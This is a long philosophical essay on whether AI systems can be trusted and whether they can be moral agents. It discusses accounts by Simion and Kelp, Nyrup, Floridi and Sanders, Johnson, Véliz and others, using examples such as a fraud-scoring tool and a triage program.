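The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen also connects trust with not checking, but he treats it as a state of mind. For him, to trust something is to rely on it while no longer asking whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope thinks about the next hold instead of the rope. Many people trust search engines and online calendars this way. Nguyen argues that creatures with limited minds have to do this, because they couldn't get anything done if they questioned everything they depend on.

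This account fits the case of the nurse. She skips the checks but keeps worrying, so she has not stopped questioning the program and does not trust it. Nguyen can also explain why people feel betrayed by objects. When someone relies on a calendar without question, it comes to work almost like part of her memory, so when it fails, she feels as if part of herself has failed.

Nguyen's account convincingly describes how people treat their phones, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to adopt that unquestioning attitude. Nguyen himself warns against the gullibility of taking outside resources into one's thinking too hastily. A climber can inspect the rope on the ground and then stop thinking about it on the rock, where doubt would be a dangerous distraction. A caseworker who reviews a program's decisions, however, is paid to question them. On this account, she could trust the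 program, but doing so would make her a worse reviewer.

### Trustworthiness as meeting the obligations of a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, focus on the system rather than the person. Governments and companies have published many lists of the properties of trustworthy AI, such as safety, fairness and explainability. Simion and Kelp object that these lists include no account of what the properties have in common. Without one, nobody can tell why a list should include explainability but not transparency, or what to do about an unusual system that the list's writers did not have in mind.

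Their answer begins with a theory of trustworthiness that covers both people and machines. Someone is maximally trustworthy at a task if she has the strongest possible disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it, and the closer she comes to this, the more trustworthy she is. Whether it is true to call her simply "trustworthy" depends on the conversation, which determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition has to be. Parents who call George a trustworthy babysitter are thinking of watching and feeding the children, not of returning library books. A doctor's patients and her hospital's managers may likewise have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy.

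Motives play no part in this, so the theory does not exclude machines straight away. But machines would need obligations, and Simion and Kelp derive these from functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood, so there is a right way for it to work, and a heart that beats too slowly is malfunctioning. An artefact can acquire functions from two sources:

- Its design function comes from its designers' intentions. An invention that never worked still has one.
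- Its etiological function comes from its history. Earlier things of the same type did something that benefited people, and this helps to explain why the type still exists. Knives have the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives cut well enough for people to go on making them.

When the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes priority. An AI system is therefore trustworthy for a task to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations its functions give it.

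The priority rule deals with bad design. Suppose a cancer-diagnosis system cannot recognise the most common tumours because of a flaw in its design plan. It does everything the plan specifies, so if only the designers' intentions counted, it would be as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours. But hospitals keep using cancer-diagnosis systems because they find tumours. The flawed system fails at what its type exists to do, which makes it less trustworthy. Simion and Kelp use the same case against an adaptation of Hawley's commitment account on which a machine's commitments come from its design. They also observe that, on Hawley's account, one way to be trustworthy is to avoid making commitments. A self-driving car with no commitment to drive anyone would then count as trustworthy, although nobody would call it a trustworthy car.

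The function of a satellite navigation system, for example, is to guide drivers by mapping an accurate route. A unit that stays in its box never guides anyone, but according to Kelp and Simion it has not failed in any obligation. Its obligation is to guide drivers accurately when it is working normally and in normal conditions. On this view, a unit that lost its signal in a tunnel would not be at fault, but one that sent a driver the wrong way despite a clear signal and a current map would be.

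The theory also explains why the lists should vary between systems. Simion and Kelp say that a credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why to improve their score. They say a diagnostic system need not explain much to patients, who would understand little of a complicated diagnosis. Both judgements are open to doubt. Patients choosing between surgery and waiting can use a simple explanation. Lenders may keep using credit scores because the scores predict who will default, whether or not anyone explains them to applicants. If that is why these systems persist, explaining scores is not part of their etiological function, even if applicants need it.

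### Whether a function creates an obligation

Dong-yong Choi, a critic of the theory, doubts that functions create obligations at all. In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being with a mind set on navigating vehicles for her whole life. She was designed to navigate and survives because she is good at it, but she has no obligation to do it. Choi asks why a navigation system with the same sort of design and history should be any different.

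Kelp and Simion reply that they never claimed that a thing must fulfil its function in all circumstances, and they use the example of the unit that nobody installs to show this. Their reply answers part of the objection by clarifying what a function requires, but it doesn't explain why the requirement is an obligation. The engineered navigator could be working normally in normal conditions and still have every right to stop. Carter (2023) defends them in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*. He thinks that the theory needs only the modest sense in which a heart should pump blood, and that people who deny that functions set norms of this kind have something awkward to explain.

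Carter is probably right that the modest sense of obligation is harmless, but it also makes the theory claim less. A heart that beats too slowly is working badly without wronging anyone. If a diagnostic system's obligations are like the heart's, then calling it untrustworthy means that it works badly by the standard for its type. A patient may want to know that, but it doesn't mean the system owed her anything.

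Choi also argues that obligations alone cannot explain trustworthiness. In Choi's example, two devices have equally strong dispositions to navigate, but only one has an obligation to do so. The other seems at least as trustworthy, and perhaps more so, since it does more than it has to. Kelp and Simion answer with two nurseries that have identical records, except that one gives each child a sticker on Fridays. Parents might prefer that nursery, but they would hardly think it more trustworthy. They might if it served healthier food instead, because nurseries have a moral and social obligation to feed children well. This reply works for nurseries but is harder to apply to Choi's second device, because guiding drivers is a much more substantial service than giving out stickers. The case makes little difference to delegation, however, because an office choosing a system needs to know how well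 it will do the required task, and can ask that without deciding whether the system also does more than it is obliged to.

Another critic, Fei Song, defends the goodwill account. She objects that if AI can be trustworthy, people can trust it, and so it must be able to betray them, which is absurd. Kelp and Simion reply with Hawley's case of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His co-workers may predict that he will bring them tomorrow and be disappointed if he doesn't, but they are not entitled to feel betrayed, because he has no duty to bring any. On this view, people are betrayed when an expectation that rests on a norm is not met, and AI systems can betray people because their functions set norms for them.

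This counts too many failures as betrayal. By the same reasoning, a kettle that will not boil betrays its owner, and we lose the contrast between a broken alarm clock and a friend who didn't bother to call. Kelp and Simion also deny that trust requires the possibility of betrayal. They argue that believers can trust God while holding that God's nature rules out betrayal. This reply is better, but they still need another way to distinguish trust from reliance.

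They also argue that AI systems are already much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, that people may refuse to rely on systems they do not trust, and that an account that lets people trust these systems could therefore do some good. It could, but the benefit comes from patients using an accurate test. Whether they must first regard the test as trustworthy, and not just as accurate, is a question about their psychology, which a definition of trust cannot answer.

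Song proposes that people should trust the whole network around an AI system if its human members have goodwill and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine works. A county might, for example, screen families using police records that contain more about poor neighbourhoods than rich ones. The objection is strong, but it is also a problem for the theory that a system is trustworthy if it does its job.

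### A system that works well against the people it judges

Carter presents that difficulty as a dilemma. A cancer-diagnosis system has what he calls a representational function, because its developers train it to represent something accurately. Many systems have other functions. DeepMind's AlphaCode writes useful programs, and YouTube's recommender system keeps people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. Researchers have found that the recommender helps spread conspiracy theories. If every kind of function counts, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. If only representational functions count, the theory can exclude the recommender, but it must also exclude AlphaCode, which seems unfair.

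Kelp and Simion accept the first alternative. They say the recommender may well be maximally trustworthy at keeping people watching. It is not trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly kills when his boss orders it. The killing is abhorrent, but his readiness to do it counts towards his trustworthiness as a gang member.

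Rune Nyrup raises the same worry about systems whose functions work against the people who have to trust them. Suppose a welfare office runs a fraud-scoring tool on 1,000 applications, of which 50 are fraudulent. The tool flags 100 applicants, 45 of them fraudulent and 55 honest, and the office suspends payment to all 100 for up to three months while it investigates. The vendor designed the tool to save agencies money by catching fraud. It does, and that is why agencies keep buying tools like it. The tool therefore performs both its design function and its etiological function well.

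On Simion and Kelp's account, the tool is a trustworthy fraud-scoring system. They could try to count the 55 mistakes against it, since a tool for finding fraud presumably ought to leave honest people alone. But if agencies keep buying it at this error rate because it saves them more than the investigations cost, its history does not obviously give it an obligation to make fewer mistakes. An honest applicant who asks whether she can trust the tool would learn only that it is good at what the office wants from it. The gang member's boss can trust him in the same sense, but the people the boss wants killed cannot.

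Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but derives an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice in which it has a role, such as diagnosing patients or deciding claims. If a good fraud officer would let people explain an odd bank transfer before cutting off their money, a practice that uses a fraud-detection tool must also give them that chance. The tool cannot phone them, but a caseworker could do so before the suspension takes effect. If the office made no such arrangement, the tool's success at catching fraud would not be enough to make it trustworthy.

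Kelp and Simion think that Nyrup's view assigns obligations too widely. It would be odd, they argue, to say that a factory robot is subject to moral norms because it does a welder's job. Nyrup worries that some practices have unjust aims, and he tentatively suggests defining social practices as ones that benefit everyone or let people hold one another appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that on that definition YouTube's recommendations might not belong to a social practice. They prefer to say that moral norms govern how people use a system, and may forbid its use altogether, without affecting how trustworthy it is.

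Their position is consistent, but it may not require the fraud tool to be just or beneficent, even though justice and beneficence are on the lists of properties they set out to explain. Their theory includes a property only where it helps explain why systems of that type continue to exist. Most people who read that a government wants trustworthy AI will assume it wants systems that treat them fairly. Nyrup's view fits this expectation much better, although people have to meet most of the obligations it assigns to the system.

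### Trust on a track record

All these accounts assume that someone can find out whether a system works. Durán and Pozzi survey the debate without proposing a new definition of trust. They argue that philosophers should settle how to establish reliability before arguing about what trust adds to it, and they compare two ways to establish reliability. Transparency means showing how the system reaches its results. Computational reliabilism is Durán and Formanek's view that people can justifiably rely on an opaque process with a good record. On this view, a process is reliable if it produces scientifically valid results more often than not.

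They illustrate transparency with a method that measures how much each input influences a result. A model classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1 percent of people with gains above $10,000 fell into that class. The method showed that his marital status, relationship and education had mattered most, although someone might suspect that the model had used his ethnicity or country of origin.

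A report like this is useful to the person concerned, but Durán and Pozzi raise two problems with it. First, the program that produces the explanation may itself be wrong or biased, so it needs checking, and so does any program used to check it. Second, knowing how a system reached its result doesn't show that the result is correct. They cite a neural network that reportedly sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 percent accuracy. Its users could learn that it used the curve of the mouth and still have no reason to think that mouths reveal criminality.

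Under computational reliabilism, the evidence for trusting a system's result comes from outside that result. Durán and Pozzi describe three sources: the system's technical performance in tests, the scientific knowledge that went into it, and scrutiny by other experts. Expert scrutiny mattered when the company BenevolentAI used its system to identify baricitinib, an existing drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the company's team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them, a discussion that didn't require either side to look inside the system.

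A track record's weakness is that it describes many cases rather than the one being decided. If a generally reliable system tells a patient with cancer that she is healthy, it still counts as reliable, and Durán and Pozzi are unsure whether doctors may go on relying on it as before. They also worry that because evidence is usually incomplete, the few available indicators can have too much influence, a problem they call "the tyranny of the few." An excellent record is a good reason for a hospital to adopt a system, but it does not help a misdiagnosed patient who wants someone to find out what happened in her case.

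They also doubt that reliability is enough for trust. A judge who sentenced people based on the face-sorting network's output would violate their rights even if the network's accuracy held up. That is certainly true, but the judge would be at fault, and giving the network a conscience would not make it a better basis for sentencing.

On Philip Nickel's account, one of several that Durán and Pozzi discuss, a doctor trusts a system when she gives it limited authority to settle certain questions and expects it to work as it should. The developers have a moral obligation to make sure that it does, so the account rightly places the fault with them when it doesn't. Nickel holds that the doctor trusts the developers through the system, but Durán and Pozzi reply that this may amount to trusting only the developers. Margit Sutrop accepts that conclusion. Her view is simpler, but it has a problem when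 a system keeps learning after its release, because the developers may be unable to foresee what it will do.

### Whether "trustworthy" says more than "reliable"

John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy argue that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI do not need morally trustworthy machines. They need to rely on a system as much as its performance warrants, and a good measure of its reliability is enough for that. Telling people that the system is morally trustworthy encourages them to treat it as a person, which makes their reliance worse.

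The argument is most effective against accounts that treat trustworthiness as a property of the system. Simion and Kelp's flawed cancer detector seemed to show that a system could reliably do what its designers specified and still not deserve trust. But the detector does not reliably find tumours, and a hospital that checked this would discover the problem without any theory of obligation. Their account does help identify which task to check, and it separates failures that justify a complaint from those that do not. For example, a computer that runs a diagnostic program may also reliably warm the room, but if it stops doing so, nobody has grounds to complain to the manufacturer.

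| Account | What it adds to reliability | Whether the addition survives |
|---|---|---|
| Taddeo | The effort that a user saves by relying on a system | As a fact about the user, who may save effort only because she has no time |
| Nguyen | The user's having stopped questioning the system | As psychology; it gives no reason to stop questioning |
| Ferrario | A measure of how efficiently someone relies on a system | As a measure of reliance, once someone has decided whose losses count |
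| Simion and Kelp | A standard, taken from the system's function, for what counts as a failure | In part: it identifies the task, but the system owes nobody anything |
| Nyrup | Norms of the practice in which the system has a role | Yes, though people have to meet most of them |
| Nickel | A moral expectation that the system will work as it should | Yes, as an obligation on developers |

A sensible rule that follows from Dorsch and Deroy's argument is to call a system "trustworthy" only when this means something more than "reliable". A hospital that calls its diagnostic program reliable can specify the task, how often the program gets it right, and for which patients. If it also calls the program trustworthy, patients may fairly ask what else it is promising. The hospital might answer that a doctor will explain each result and that someone will investigate mistakes. Those are good promises,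 but they are the hospital's, so patients will have to judge whether the hospital is likely to keep them.

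## Agency without a mind

A diagnostic program can't make promises to patients, but some philosophers think a program can still act, and even act rightly or wrongly, without intending or feeling anything. If they are right, software that ranks patients or suspends payments could already be a moral agent.

### What engineers and philosophers call an agent

The "AI agents" that software companies sell are language models with tools, but engineers have long used the word more broadly. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, so a thermostat is an agent. A program that books its owner's flights is also an agent in roughly the sense that an estate agent is, because it does a job for somebody else.

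According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agency in a very broad sense is virtually everywhere, but the word normally refers to the performance of intentional actions. Suppose a woman comes home, turns on the light and unknowingly frightens off a burglar. Frightening the burglar is also something she did, because she turned on the light intentionally. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) summarises the standard theory, on which an event is an intentional action if it has the right causal connection to certain mental states, usually beliefs, desires and intentions. A timer could have turned on the same light and frightened the same burglar, but it has no such mental states, so on this theory it would not have acted intentionally.

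Calling a product an "AI agent" therefore doesn't show that it is an agent in the philosophers' sense. Whether language models have anything like beliefs and intentions is a separate question, and the accounts of agency that most easily include machines are meant to work without answering it.

The philosopher Wayne Wu begins *Wu, Movements of the Mind. Post 1* by distinguishing actions from reflexes. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, one stimulus produces one response. A nurse who could examine either of two patients or send either to the waiting room has four possible pairings of patient and response, and she can't carry them all out at once. Wu calls this a Selection Problem and argues that every action is a solution to one. He uses the term "bias" for whatever inside the agent explains why one pairing was selected. An intention is one kind of bias, but there are many others, some of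 them automatic.

*Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) objects that some intentional actions are causally inevitable, so they cannot be choices among several possible actions. A father who sees his daughter step into the road may be unable to do anything except grab her, yet he grabs her intentionally. Wu also makes the weaker claim that most of the actions philosophers care about are solutions to Selection Problems, which the father's case does not refute. Decisions about whom to treat first or which family to investigate are clearly solutions to Selection Problems.

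A triage program, which sorts emergency patients by urgency, has the same structure. It takes in many records, can assign each patient to any of several categories, and contains weights that explain each assignment. But the inputs in Wu's account are psychological states, such as seeing one patient and remembering another. Applying the account to a triage program keeps the structure without the psychology, which leaves only the minimal agency that even a lift controller has.

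### Floridi and Sanders's three criteria

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, went further and argued that some programs are moral agents. They thought philosophers had failed to define agency because they hadn't specified how they were describing the thing they called an agent. For example, a car's owner might mention its anti-theft device, a mechanic its worn leather and replacement engine, and an economist the price of its spare parts. Each describes the same car at a different level of abstraction, which is a set of observable features, each with a range of possible values.

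At a very abstract level, an agent is anything that produces an effect on its surroundings. Earthquakes do that, so Floridi and Sanders add features to the description until it excludes them. They treat a system as something that has states and moves between them according to rules, and they require three things of it:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a direct response to anything outside it.
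- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

Each criterion applies only at a given level of abstraction. Someone who films a rock for thirty seconds will see no interaction between the rock and its environment, but over a few thousand years erosion would make the interaction obvious.

Floridi and Sanders's best example is Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to move. The coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. An operator finds the box for the current position, picks a bead at random and makes the move it represents. After the game, the operator adjusts the beads in every box used, removing one of the colour picked if Menace lost, adding one if it drew and adding three if it won.

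Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads each for a corner, an edge and the centre. The chance of opening in a corner is 4 in 12, or 33 percent. If Menace opens there and wins, the box will contain seven corner beads out of 15, and the chance will rise to 47 percent. If it loses, the chance will fall to 3 in 11, or 27 percent. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on how much an observer can see. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond to the opponent's moves and change state by a process she can't predict, so it seems interactive and autonomous, but she can't see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it is also adaptive and meets all three criteria. But someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that Menace always follows the same rule, drawing a bead from the right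 box, and that only the contents of the boxes change. Floridi and Sanders say that at that level Menace is not adaptive and so is not an agent.

### Morality as a threshold

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine a security camera filming two carers, H and W. Both monitor a patient, adjust the temperature of her room and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient, or W cures her. One carer is a human being and the other is a machine, but the camera doesn't show which is which. Floridi and Sanders argue that if we can't tell them apart, we should accept that both are moral agents.

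Two carers can fit the same description without both being moral agents, just as water and vodka can look the same in a photograph. A critic will say that the description leaves out what makes one carer a moral agent, such as her knowing what death is. Floridi and Sanders answer several criticisms of this kind. They say that adding goals to the description would not distinguish the carers, because machines can pursue goals too. They also say that nobody can observe another person's intentions directly, so a judgement about agency should rest on what people can observe. Finally, they consider the machine free enough for their purposes because it would have acted differently if it had "chosen" differently.

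The argument that intentions can't be observed is the best of these, but it doesn't show that we should ignore them. A jury can't observe a defendant's intentions either. It infers them from what he bought, said and searched for, and it would be strange to tell the jury to ignore them for that reason. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* claims only that something can be a source of good or evil, and "accountable" in that thin sense, without being open to blame. It does not deny that intentions matter to whether an agent deserves blame. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* takes the more usual view that anything subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour in the full sense. The disagreement is partly about how to use a word, but it affects how much we can conclude from calling a program a moral agent.

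Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil agents using a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observable features and returns a single value. People set an upper limit on this value in advance, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if its actions never take the value above the tolerance, and morally evil if any of them does.

Their example of an email filter shows how the choice of function matters. In earlier work they had counted a filter's action as bad if it misdirected even one message. Since a filter learns its user's preferences gradually, they now thought it more realistic to allow a fixed percentage of errors. They also find a threshold for Menace. Sold as a computer game, Menace would behave unethically if it kept losing after a reasonable learning period, because the game would be too easy and might fail in the market. Most people would call such a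 game disappointing rather than unethical. This suggests that the function can measure success at almost anything, and that somebody has to supply the moral judgement separately.

A triage program is a higher-stakes example of the same thing. Suppose it takes in patients' symptoms and puts each patient in the "immediate" or the "waiting" queue. It raises a waiting patient's priority as time passes, even if nobody enters anything new, and every night it revises its weights using the doctors' findings. So for the staff, it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. In one month it sorts 1,000 patients, of whom 100 need immediate care, and it wrongly sends four of them to wait. Three of those four are among the 20 urgent patients aged over 80.

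| What the hospital measures | Tolerance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all urgent patients sent to wait | 5 percent | 4 percent | Good |
| The same share in each age group | 5 percent | 15 percent for patients over 80, 1.25 percent for the rest | Evil |
| Number of urgent patients sent to wait | None | Four | Evil |

The program behaved the same way in every row. The first verdict changes if the hospital records age or lowers the tolerance to 3 percent. A useless program that marked everyone "immediate" would pass all three tests unless the hospital also measured how many people it sent to the front of the queue needlessly. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement. People also have to decide what to measure and which patients to group together. Once they have done so, the threshold is a good standard for monitoring the program,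 but calling the program "good" then means only that it has stayed within a limit somebody else chose.

### Whether levels make agency arbitrary

The nurses who watch the triage program improve over several months can call it an agent. The engineer who wrote the nightly update can see that the program applies a fixed procedure to changing data, so at her level it is not an agent, and therefore not a moral agent either. Floridi and Sanders accept this, and think the nurses' more abstract level suits most commercial software because users normally can't read the code. But then a company could change whether its program is a moral agent by publishing the code or keeping it secret, even if nothing changed for patients.

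*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defends levels as a way of analysing things, without claiming that the world itself comes in layers. It also argues that some levels are better than others, judged, for example, by how informative and coherent they are and how much they explain. That answers the objection that the choice of level is arbitrary, but it is awkward for the claim that Menace is an agent. Someone who can count the beads can give the exact probability of the next move, which the spectators at the tournament can't do. By this standard, the more detailed level, at which Menace is not an agent, seems better.

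A defender could reply that more detail doesn't always explain more. Nobody would explain a bad dinner party by describing the guests' molecules. Similarly, "it has learned to avoid openings that lose" may explain Menace's play better than an inventory of 300 boxes. This reply is reasonable because it makes the right level of detail depend on the question, which is less worrying than making it depend on taste.

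The method works less well for people. If neuroscientists could one day observe every rule by which a nurse's brain learns, she would no longer count as adaptive at that level of description, but nobody would conclude that she had stopped being an agent. Floridi and Sanders mention but don't settle the dispute over whether science could ever describe a person this way. A simple fix would be to call something adaptive whenever experience changes how it behaves, whether or not an observer can see the mechanism. The nurse would then still be an agent, but so would Menace, even to the person looking into the boxes, which might persuade some readers that this kind of agency is not worth much.

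*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises the way Floridi and Sanders use all three criteria, and *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between human moral agents and computers. The method can serve different purposes because its users choose what each level includes. A hospital deciding whether to install the triage program should choose a level that includes both the patients' outcomes and the nightly update, since the update can make last year's test results obsolete. A patient who wants to know why older people waited longer needs a level that also includes the people who decided what the program would learn from.

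### Accounts that ask for more

Several philosophers ask for more than Floridi and Sanders do and for less than a full human mind. James Moor's classification of 2006, which Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes as a dominant one in the literature on AI, shows how much room there is between the two. Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

- An ethical impact agent does things that have ethical consequences. Most or all autonomous systems are agents of this kind.
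- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it gives customers the right money.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical problems and work out what to do about them.
- A full ethical agent can do this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult is the usual example.

The triage program has ethical consequences for patients, and if its designers limited how long anyone could wait, it is also an implicit ethical agent. It isn't an explicit ethical agent, because nothing in its weights represents a duty or a conflict between duties. Floridi and Sanders would still call it a moral agent, which sounds much grander than Moor's classification but describes the same facts.

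In 2006, John Sullins proposed three conditions for a robot to be a moral agent. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and users. Explaining its behaviour must require ascribing to it a disposition or intention to do good or harm. And it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of responsibility to some other moral agent. A robot carer that left a routine task to stay with a frightened patient might meet all three conditions. Sullins did not require the robot to be a person or conscious.

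The second condition depends on what other explanations people have, and a hospital visitor may have fewer than the robot's engineer. The third depends on how much behaviour is enough to show understanding. If the robot stays with a frightened patient because its designers gave it a rule about raised voices, it would also stay with a patient who was shouting at a football match. Testing it on cases like that would help show whether it responds to fear or to noise. Unlike Floridi and Sanders's conditions, Sullins's at least direct attention to such tests.

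Daniel Dennett proposed a different requirement for moral responsibility in a 1997 essay on HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. He already held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by ascribing them to it. On that view, a chess computer wants to protect its queen, but it has no beliefs about its own beliefs or desires about its own desires. Dennett called a system that has them a higher-order intentional system, and he thought only such a system could be morally responsible. A man who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't is one. HAL is also one in the film, because it can reflect on its own mistakes and on what the crew believe about it.

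This requirement matters in practice because an agent that can represent its own aims can in principle find one of them objectionable. The triage program can lower its error rate, but it cannot evaluate whether minimising errors is the right aim when the errors mostly affect old people. However, Dennett's higher-order states are still ones that observers ascribe to make predictions, so they will not satisfy critics who want the agent to really care about its aims.

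In 2021, Christian List compared AI systems with group agents such as companies and courts, which many people already treat as agents although they are not human beings. An agent, in his sense, has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, if a company's accounts show that a factory is losing money and its strategy calls for a profit, its board may close the factory.

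List and Philip Pettit had argued earlier that talk of a company's beliefs is more than shorthand for what its members believe. Suppose three managers agree to close a ward if, and only if, it is both unsafe and too expensive to repair. The first manager thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only unsafe, and the third thinks it is only too expensive to repair. If they vote on each point separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the committee has to close the ward even though only the first manager thinks it should close. The committee's judgement follows from its members' views and its rules, but most of the members disagree with it.

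If an organisation can be an agent without a brain of its own, it is harder to exclude AI systems simply because they are machines. But Semler points out that a company contains conscious people even if it isn't conscious as a group, and that someone who thinks agency requires consciousness could say these people make the company's agency possible. The managers who find that their rules have closed a ward they wanted to keep open can be appalled, and can change the rules. The triage program contains nobody who could do that, so any such correction has to come from the hospital around it.

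### Whether artefacts have intentions of their own

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems*, a paper of 2006, argued that philosophers had wrongly assumed that computers must be either moral agents or morally neutral. She thought they were neither. Her argument against their being agents goes roughly like this:

1. For something to be an action, its causes must include the agent's own intending to act, which arises from the agent's freedom.
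2. A computer system is directed at certain results only because its designers made it so and its users set it going.
3. A computer system therefore has no intending of its own, and is part of human action without being an actor by itself.

On the account of action that Johnson uses, an agent's mental states cause an outward event, which affects someone who can be helped or harmed. She grants that computers meet every condition except the one about mental states. Changes inside a computer can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, but the computer does not intend to act. John and Jack might have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each might have a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. Johnson says the difference lies in John's intending to act, which he forms freely.

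A landmine illustrates the second premise. Many years after a war, a child steps on one and dies. Nobody intended to kill this child, and the mine was operating without anyone's help. But it was there, ready to explode under a certain weight, because its designers and some soldiers had intended it to be. Johnson says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. Even if it learns better methods than its designer knows, it learns in the way the designer programmed it to.

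The best reply is that an intention's origin doesn't determine whose it is. A surgeon may get her ambition from her parents and her technique from her teachers, but the operation is still hers. The fact that a program learns as its designers arranged doesn't by itself rule it out either, since children learn with brains they didn't design. Johnson would say that the surgeon is free and the program isn't. But Johnson also describes human freedom as somewhat mysterious, and says we have no way of knowing whether a computer's non-deterministic behaviour is, or will be, like ours in the way that matters. This supports doubt about whether computers can be moral agents, but not her conclusion that they never can be.

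The reply is less convincing for actual programs, because the triage program can't reject its purpose and stop sorting patients the way a surgeon can reject her parents' ambition and become a baker. Johnson's description of designer, artefact and user acting together is more accurate for such programs than a description of the program acting alone. It also explains why she objects to some of Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction. She considers a level irrelevant to whether a machine is a moral agent if it separates the machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. If designers can't predict what their program will do, she concludes that they are putting other people at risk rather than that the program has become independent of them.

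### Whether a moral agent must be able to feel

Véliz thinks that Floridi and Sanders removed the most important condition of all, which is sentience, the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. She adapts an old thought experiment about "zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. A moral zombie gives to charity, betrays its friends and apologises, and feels nothing at any point. Algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform, though a program that selects job applicants is far from resembling a whole person. Véliz argues that neither can be a moral agent:

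1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Nothing is a reason for an agent unless it matters to the agent, and nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
3. Algorithms cannot feel, as far as anyone has evidence to suggest.
4. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

A robot might see a man struggling with his shopping and offer to carry it. For Véliz, the man's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no desires and doesn't know what an ache feels like. It is following an instruction from its designers that happens to match what a kind person would do. She expects such instructions to fail in unfamiliar cases. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, but vaccinations often make children cry, and vaccinating them is right. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but will then have to add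 another for the next such case.

Her argument would also change Moor's classification. If only a sentient being can really identify an ethical problem and respond to it adequately, then every explicit ethical agent is also a full one.

Semler gives the most careful reply. She asks whether we could in principle build a moral agent without consciousness, and examines four capacities that moral agency seems to require: acting, possessing moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. She argues that none of them requires consciousness. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport accordingly, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker pen to write on the board without any particular feeling of wanting it. People also have concepts, such as equality, that don't seem to consist of feelings.

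Semler does not claim that existing systems meet this standard. To possess a moral concept, a system would have to apply it in sophisticated ways, as people do, and at least distinguish moral rules from conventions. It would also need access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of the system is available for reasoning and memory elsewhere. Her reply therefore denies Véliz's second premise but does not support the claim that the triage program is a moral agent.

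The examples are convincing for beliefs and for wanting a marker pen. Pain is a harder case, because much of what makes cruelty wrong seems to depend on how pain feels. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because she thinks they can imagine it from other pain they have felt. It is difficult to see how a being that has never felt any pain could do this, but it is also unclear whether it would need to share the experience to treat other people's reports of it as decisive.

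Véliz also cites psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy. They are good evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency, but weaker evidence that sentience matters, because they feel pleasure and pain yet lack concern for other people. If moral agency requires such concern, Véliz still has to show that only a sentient being could have it. She may be able to, since concern without any feeling doesn't seem like real concern.

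### Whether engineering rules out autonomy

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raised a different objection in 2019. They were willing to suppose that engineers might one day give a robot every capacity that a moral agent needs. It would still not be fit to be held responsible, they argued, because of how it came to have those capacities:

1. A morally responsible agent must be autonomous.
2. Whether someone is autonomous depends partly on history. People are not autonomous with respect to values that others have installed in them by bypassing their ability to control their own mental lives.
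3. Engineers install a robot's values and capacities in just this way.
4. A robot is therefore not autonomous, however sophisticated it is.

The second premise comes from Alfred Mele, who illustrated it with two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has chosen to live that way. Beth is equally talented but prefers a more relaxed life, until her dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up as devoted to her work as Ann and as satisfied with her priorities. Most people feel that Beth's new devotion isn't her own. Since she and Ann now have the same values and abilities, only their histories can explain the difference.

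The objection avoids the problems of Johnson's and Véliz's arguments, since it doesn't depend on whether machines have intentions or feelings. But the comparison with Beth is imperfect. The brainwashers wronged her by overriding her existing character and her ability to judge whether to change it. A new robot has no earlier character to override. In that respect it is more like a small child, whose first values also come from other people, before the child can assess them. Children become autonomous by learning to question those values. A robot that could examine its original values and give some up might become autonomous in a similar way.

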